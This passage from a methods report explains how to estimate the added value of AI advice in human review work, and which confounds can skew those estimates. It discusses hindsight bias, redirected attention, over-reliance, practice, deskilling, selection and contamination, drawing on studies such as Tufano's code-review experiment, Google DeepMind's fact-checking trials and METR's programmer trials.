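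The poor results from job training and the business competition do not contradict this, because they concern which people benefited, not which items were hard. A trainee's earnings also depend on much besides the course, so a modest error in estimating what they would have earned without it can exceed the course's effect.

Self-reports are much less reliable for comparing users than for comparing suggestions, because some users are more prone to hindsight bias than others. Among Fischhoff's volunteers, the number of answers out of 25 that leaned toward the bias ranged from 9 to 23. If one team says it would have found 70% of the AI's points and another says 40%, the first team may be more skilled or just more prone to the bias. Researchers can reasonably use self-reports to rank suggestions when the same users have judged all of them, preferably with dozens of answers for each suggestion.

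### Time saved and problems noticed

Discounting every claim that AI helped, as someone who has heard about METR's trial might, could make estimates less accurate when the AI's help consists of noticing problems. Suppose users accept 100 correct suggestions and say they would have found 70 of those problems themselves, which implies an uplift of 30. Someone who assumes that people exaggerate AI's benefits might lower this to 20. But if hindsight bias led users to say they would have found 15 problems that they would in fact have missed, the true uplift is 45, and the estimate should have been raised.

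Estimating how long a task would have taken alone is different from judging whether one would have noticed a particular flaw. Participants in METR's trial, its survey and the experiments by Yu and colleagues were asked about time, effort or value, not whether they would have noticed a specific problem. Hindsight research is closer to that question and suggests the opposite error, but it used trivia and stories from history, not flaws in people's own work. Gratitude could also outweigh hindsight bias for some users.

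Researchers can measure the error in users' estimates for their own tool by giving a random share of documents to an unaided second-look control group. Suppose assisted users say they had, on average, a 45% chance of finding the problems the AI raised if they had read for another 30 minutes, and the control group finds 25% of them in that time. The users have then overstated what they would have found by 20 percentage points and understated the uplift by the same amount. Like the correction for misreported memories, this adjustment applies only to similar users, documents and suggestions.

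## Confounds that imitate or hide added value

A control group shows what people find without advice, so researchers do not have to rely on users' own estimates. The difference between the groups can still mislead, because advice also changes where people look and how long they work, and over time it can change how good they are at the task. Some people may also decline to take part if they might have to work without AI, which changes who is in the study.

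### Redirected attention

People given a list of suggestions look more at the places it mentions and less at the rest. Tufano and colleagues measured this with 29 professional developers, who wrote 72 reviews of short programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic. A third of the reviews started from a blank page, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a list of exactly the planted problems. The researchers had compiled this list themselves but told the developers that an AI had produced it.

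| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | List of all planted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

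Developers who started from GPT-4's review each reported about four more problems, but no more of the planted ones. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted problems 2.2 on average and GPT-4's other suggestions 1.6, so the additional findings were mostly minor. Neither the AI review nor the complete list saved time, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

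GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers given these reviews kept all of those problems, they must have found only about one in seven of the rest to reach their total of 50%. Developers working alone found half of all the planted problems. The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. But it fits the researchers' conclusion that people barely searched beyond GPT-4's list.

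Individual developers commented on about as many lines with the AI review as without it, but their pooled reviews covered less of the program. Developers without the AI review looked at different parts, while those who had it converged on the same ones. A team whose members all read the same AI review could therefore find less as a group, even if each member does as well as before.

The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition. The odds of finding a planted problem were almost identical with and without GPT-4's review, but the 95% interval runs from about half to about double, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

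Redirected attention is a real effect of the advice, and a comparison of complete reviews counts it correctly. Scoring only the problems that the AI raised causes bias, because researchers then see the gains on the AI's list and miss the losses elsewhere. To detect those losses, researchers can plant problems that the AI's saved list omits and compare how often each group finds them. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own, and a study can test that order against the usual one.

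### Over-reliance on the AI's verdict

People may also replace their own conclusion with the AI's, which helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both effects in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Paid online raters judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

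One group of raters worked without the fact-checker, and nine other groups, with about 72 people each, saw different parts of its output. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of these, so raters had good reason to use their own judgment.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
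|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is not in the paper's text but follows from the other figures in the row. Reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. The overall gain was small and statistically insignificant, so someone who looked only at that figure might conclude that raters had mostly ignored the advice.

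Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score led to over-reliance even without the reasoning. Neither search results alone nor a "debate" format, which showed raters one argument for the sentence's accuracy and one against, made much difference.

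The choice of sentences can reverse the ranking. At the rates in the table, raters who saw verdicts would outperform those who saw only quotations if the AI judged more than roughly 74% of sentences correctly. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, it judged 87.7% correctly. The rates would differ somewhat on easier sentences, but a study using a typical sample could well have favoured the version that left people least able to catch the AI's mistakes.

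Over-reliance inflates the estimate of added value whenever the AI is right more often in the study than it will be in use. Researchers should report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, and include enough incorrect advice to measure its effect. In a document review, signs of over-reliance are that users accept the AI's false alarms and delete correct points of their own.

### Extra time and effort

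Advice also gives people a reason to keep working. In the code-review experiment, developers with GPT-4's review took 14 minutes longer on average, although this difference could be due to chance. Unaided developers reported 7.7 problems in 42 minutes. At that rate, they would have reported about 2.6 more in another 14 minutes, which is over half of the 4.1-problem gap between the groups. Unaided developers would probably have slowed down, so the extra time likely explains less of the gap than this.

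A second-look control removes the difference in time, but people told only to look again get less guidance than people given a list of AI advice. A list can help by prompting them to reopen the appendix or check one more table, even if nothing on it is new or correct. To separate this effect from that of the advice's content, researchers can give another group a generic checklist, with items such as "Check that the percentages add up" and "Check that the tests suit the participants' ages".

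In the invented example with 100 real problems, people who took a second look finished with 50 and people who saw the AI's suggestions finished with 65. A checklist group might finish with 56:

| Group | Problems found | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Second look, no list | 50 | |
| Second look with a generic checklist | 56 | 6, from general reminders |
| Second look with the AI's suggestions | 65 | 9, from what the AI noticed in this document |

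The uplift is still 15 for an organisation that would otherwise give its staff nothing. But an organisation that could hand out a one-page checklist should expect the AI to add only nine findings beyond what the checklist would produce.

A checklist is a demanding comparison because it contains useful advice. An item about participants' ages, for example, could lead a foundation reviewer to notice that a reading test is unsuitable for them. To test whether any list would have had the same effect, researchers need a placebo list that resembles the AI's advice in length and tone but contains no information about the document's flaws.

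Researchers can make a placebo list from suggestions the AI wrote for other documents. Most of these will be false alarms in the new document, so people waste time on them and may stop trusting the list. The placebo group could then do worse than people with no list, which would make the AI's content look more valuable than it is. A safer placebo directs people to randomly chosen passages, for example "Look again at the second table", without claiming that anything is wrong there. Researchers should ask everyone at the end whether they thought their list was genuine, because a placebo is a weak control if most people recognize it as fake.

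The interface alone can also affect results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features turned off. It also recommends logging active time, idle time and revisions, and reporting results both with and without an adjustment for time. The adjusted result needs to be interpreted cautiously because the advice affects how long people work.

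People who know they are in the control group may also change their effort. The same guidelines describe participants who become discouraged because they did not get the AI, which inflates its apparent benefit. They also describe others who work harder to prove they can match the AI, which hides some of its benefit. Assisted participants may try harder at first because the tool is new. A placebo list reduces all three problems, since everyone receives something. Promising the control group access to the AI afterwards may also limit discouragement.

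Paying raters for accuracy is another way to change their effort. Jain and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for raters who were right at least 80% of the time. Quotations had raised accuracy by 6.0 percentage points without the bonus. With the bonus, accuracy was 68.9% without quotations and 72.4% with them, a gain of 3.5 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

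Jain and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the bonus reduced the benefit of assistance. The gain from assistance was 6.0 points without the bonus and 3.5 points with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The bonus also did not significantly improve unaided accuracy overall, and the assisted raters with a bonus did their work a week later than the other groups. A smaller benefit would still make sense if the quotations partly replaced research that well-paid raters do anyway.

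### Practice

In the Google DeepMind experiments, unaided raters judged 75.1% of all the sentences correctly in the first wave and 82.7% in a later wave with the same pool of raters. Practice probably explains much of the rise, although the most capable raters may also have been the most likely to stay.

By then, the quotations no longer helped (p = 0.65). The version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, which had previously made no significant difference to overall accuracy, now made raters significantly less accurate. If a company had measured the benefit in the first weeks and assumed it would last, it would have kept paying for assistance that had become useless or harmful.

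Practice inflates measured uplift when people do the assisted work after the unaided work. One comparison by Jain and colleagues has this weakness. They combined people and AI by accepting the AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and using the raters' majority vote otherwise. This method was right 89.3% of the time with votes from unaided raters in the first wave, and 91.3% of the time with votes from raters who had the quotations and worked later, a significant improvement. But the later study was open to everyone who had taken part before, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

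In the last wave, the same method reached 90.3% even though assistance no longer added anything. Practice could therefore explain about half of the two-point gain. It could explain more, because the last wave collected fewer ratings per sentence and majority votes are less accurate with fewer voters.

Researchers can avoid this bias by running an unaided group at the same time as every assisted one, as Jain and colleagues did in their main comparison. In a longer study, they should repeat the comparison as people gain experience. Unaided scores that rise between sessions are the clearest sign that an old baseline no longer applies.

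### Loss of skill

AI can also make people worse at working alone, at least temporarily. If researchers measure the unaided baseline after people have been using AI, this effect lowers the baseline and inflates the measured uplift.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 354 people to solve 15 fraction problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The AI already had the solutions, so participants could get the right answer just by asking. It then disappeared without warning. People who had used it solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

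Part of that gap came from how the researchers excluded people. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure participants could do basic fractions. But people with the AI could pass this test without knowing any mathematics. The test removed or helped to remove about a quarter of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the weak participants who remained were mostly in the AI group.

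In a second experiment, with 667 people, Liu and colleagues based the exclusions on a short test that everyone took before anyone had AI. They also gave the control group what was in effect a placebo, a sidebar that showed solutions participants had already seen and disappeared at the same point as the AI. They excluded about 12% of each group, and the gap in the final problems shrank to six points (71% against 77%, p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

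The six-point gap is more trustworthy than the original 17-point gap, but it does not show that anyone lost an ability. The control group had just solved 11 similar problems on their own, while many in the AI group had asked for the answers and missed that practice. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, and less motivated participants may have been more likely to ask for answers.

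Using AI can lower people's later unaided scores, which matters most in a crossover design, where half of the participants work with AI first and then alone. If their unaided scores fall by six points, the average unaided score across both halves falls by three, and a true uplift of ten points appears as 13. People can also learn from good advice, which raises their later unaided scores and makes the uplift look smaller. Comparing the unaided scores of people who worked alone first with those of people who worked alone second shows which effect is larger, after allowing for ordinary practice. Using different people in each condition avoids both biases.

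Evidence on longer use of AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations they did without AI was 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the fall.

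A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
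| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. This trial was not randomised either. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, and the interval for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a modest loss. The two studies also measured detection differently. Together they leave it unclear whether medical AI causes a lasting loss of skill, so researchers should check for one rather than assume it.

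The right baseline depends on the decision. Suppose doctors like those in the Polish study detected adenomas in 30% of examinations with AI. That is 1.6 points above their original unaided rate of 28.4%, and 7.6 points above their later unaided rate of 22.4%. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the tool should use the first difference, because the other six points only replace what its doctors would have lost. A hospital deciding whether to switch the tool off should use the second, at least until its doctors have had time to recover their skill.

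### Selection

Random assignment makes groups comparable only among the people and tasks that enter the study. METR (2026) ran into this problem in the follow-up to its 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers. The follow-up began in August 2025 and used newer tools. Its 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, completed more than 800 tasks. As before, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task the programmers listed.

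| | Estimated effect of allowing AI on completion time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| The ten who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| The 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

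If participants withhold the tasks on which AI would save them the most time, a study will understate the benefit even if its randomisation works perfectly. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours with AI. Without it, five would still take two hours and the other five would take six, so AI halves the average time from four hours to two. If she withholds three of the six-hour tasks, the average time without AI for the remaining seven is only 3.1 hours, and AI appears to save 36%.

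METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speed-up. This is plausible, but it assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, and the programmers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the average effect. If programmers withhold tasks because they dislike working without AI rather than because it is much slower, the bias could be small. METR notes that the problem seems to affect a minority of programmers and tasks. If programmers had held back a tenth of their tasks and AI would have halved the time on those, the new programmers' average saving would rise from 4% to about 9%.

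Selection continued after random assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly abandoned the long ones, the unaided tasks they finished were unusually quick, which again hides the benefit of AI. Programmers also sometimes worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some produced more tests or documentation with AI, so the times being compared did not always cover the same amount of work.

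METR is considering several alternatives:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay could make people more willing to accept the restriction.
- Fixed tasks chosen by the researchers would prevent people from withholding any.
- Assigning each programmer to one condition for all their work would remove much of the reason to withhold particular tasks, but would make it harder to recruit people and would detect effects less reliably.

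Researchers studying advice on documents can usually avoid the problem by choosing which documents participants review. If participants bring their own, researchers should ask them to list every eligible document, including any they would rather not submit, and should report how the withheld documents differ from the submitted ones. They should also compare the proportions of unfinished work and excluded participants between groups. The first experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much an exclusion rule can distort results when one group can use AI to satisfy it.

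### Contamination

The opposite problem arises when people agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. The study then compares AI-aided work with a mixture of aided and unaided work, which usually makes the advice appear to add less than it does.

An early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that 33–46% of online workers paid to write summaries had used a language model. The estimate combined keystroke records with a program that recognised AI-written text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used one when they received no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half.

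Both studies used a task that AI does well and that workers had a financial reason to finish quickly, so the percentages may not apply to professional reviewers. AI is also far more widely used now than in 2023. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, and 44% of them had noticed AI use in data they had collected from online workers. This shows that the problem is common across studies, but it doesn't show what share of participants cheat.

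People can also use AI without meaning to, when a search engine puts AI answers in its results. Researchers can block those answers. But if people normally see such answers at work, the answers belong in the unaided baseline, and blocking them would make the advice being tested look more useful than it will be in practice.

A simple calculation shows how much contamination matters. If a share x of the control group uses AI and benefits from it as much as the assisted group does, then

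measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − x)

With 30% contamination, a true gain of 18 percentage points appears as 12.6. A study designed to detect a rise from 27% to 45% needs 108 people in each group, but with this much contamination it needs about 231. A trial of the original size might show no significant effect, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that the advice added nothing.

Researchers who know what share of each group used AI can correct for AI use in the control group by dividing the measured difference in outcomes by the difference in those shares. If 90% of the assisted group and 30% of the control group used AI, and the groups differ by nine points, the effect among people whose use depended on their assigned group is 9 / 0.6 = 15 points. This assumes that the AI the control group used was as helpful as the AI in the study. It also requires an accurate measure of use, which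 is hard to get from people who have broken the rules.

According to Velutharambath and colleagues, researchers most often detect AI use from a distinctive writing style and unusually fast work. Overly similar answers are another sign, since the 2023 study of prevention found that AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled each other. None of these signs is proof, and removing everyone who looks suspicious can also create a selection problem. The people who cheat may be those who found the task hardest, so the remaining control group would be unusually capable.

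Preventing the control group from using AI is better than trying to detect it afterward. Researchers can use unpublished documents, supervise people in person, or provide computers that block AI tools and record the screen. Both groups should work under the same restrictions, apart from the assisted group's access to the advice. Disabling copy and paste only for the control group, for example, would slow that group down for a reason unrelated to AI. Asking participants at the end whether they used AI can help estimate how much use remains, if the question is anonymous and makes clear that the answer won't affect anyone's pay.

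| Confound | Effect on the estimated uplift | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected attention | Too high if researchers score only the problems the AI raised | Assisted people find fewer of the problems missing from the AI's list | Plant problems both on and off a saved list, and test showing the list after a first reading |
| Over-reliance | Too high if the AI is right more often in the study than in normal use | Assisted people do worse than unaided people when the AI is wrong | Include enough wrong advice and report those cases separately |
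| Extra time and effort | Usually too high | The assisted group works longer, or a checklist produces much of the same gain | Equal total time, with a checklist or placebo list for another group |
| Control group's reaction to missing out | Too high if people give up, too low if they compete | Effort changes once people learn which group they are in | A placebo list, or a promise of AI access afterwards |
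| Practice | Too high if assisted work comes later, or if an early gain fades | Unaided scores rise between sessions | An unaided group in every session |
| Loss of skill | Too high for a decision about introducing the AI | Unaided scores fall after people have used AI | A baseline from before people use AI, or different people in each condition |
| Selection | Too low if people withhold the work AI helps most, and in either direction if people drop out | Withheld tasks, or unequal shares of unfinished work and exclusions | Documents chosen by the researchers, and exclusions based on a test before assignment |
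| Contamination | Usually too low | Fast, polished and similar answers in the control group | Supervision, blocked AI tools, and a measure of AI use in both groups |
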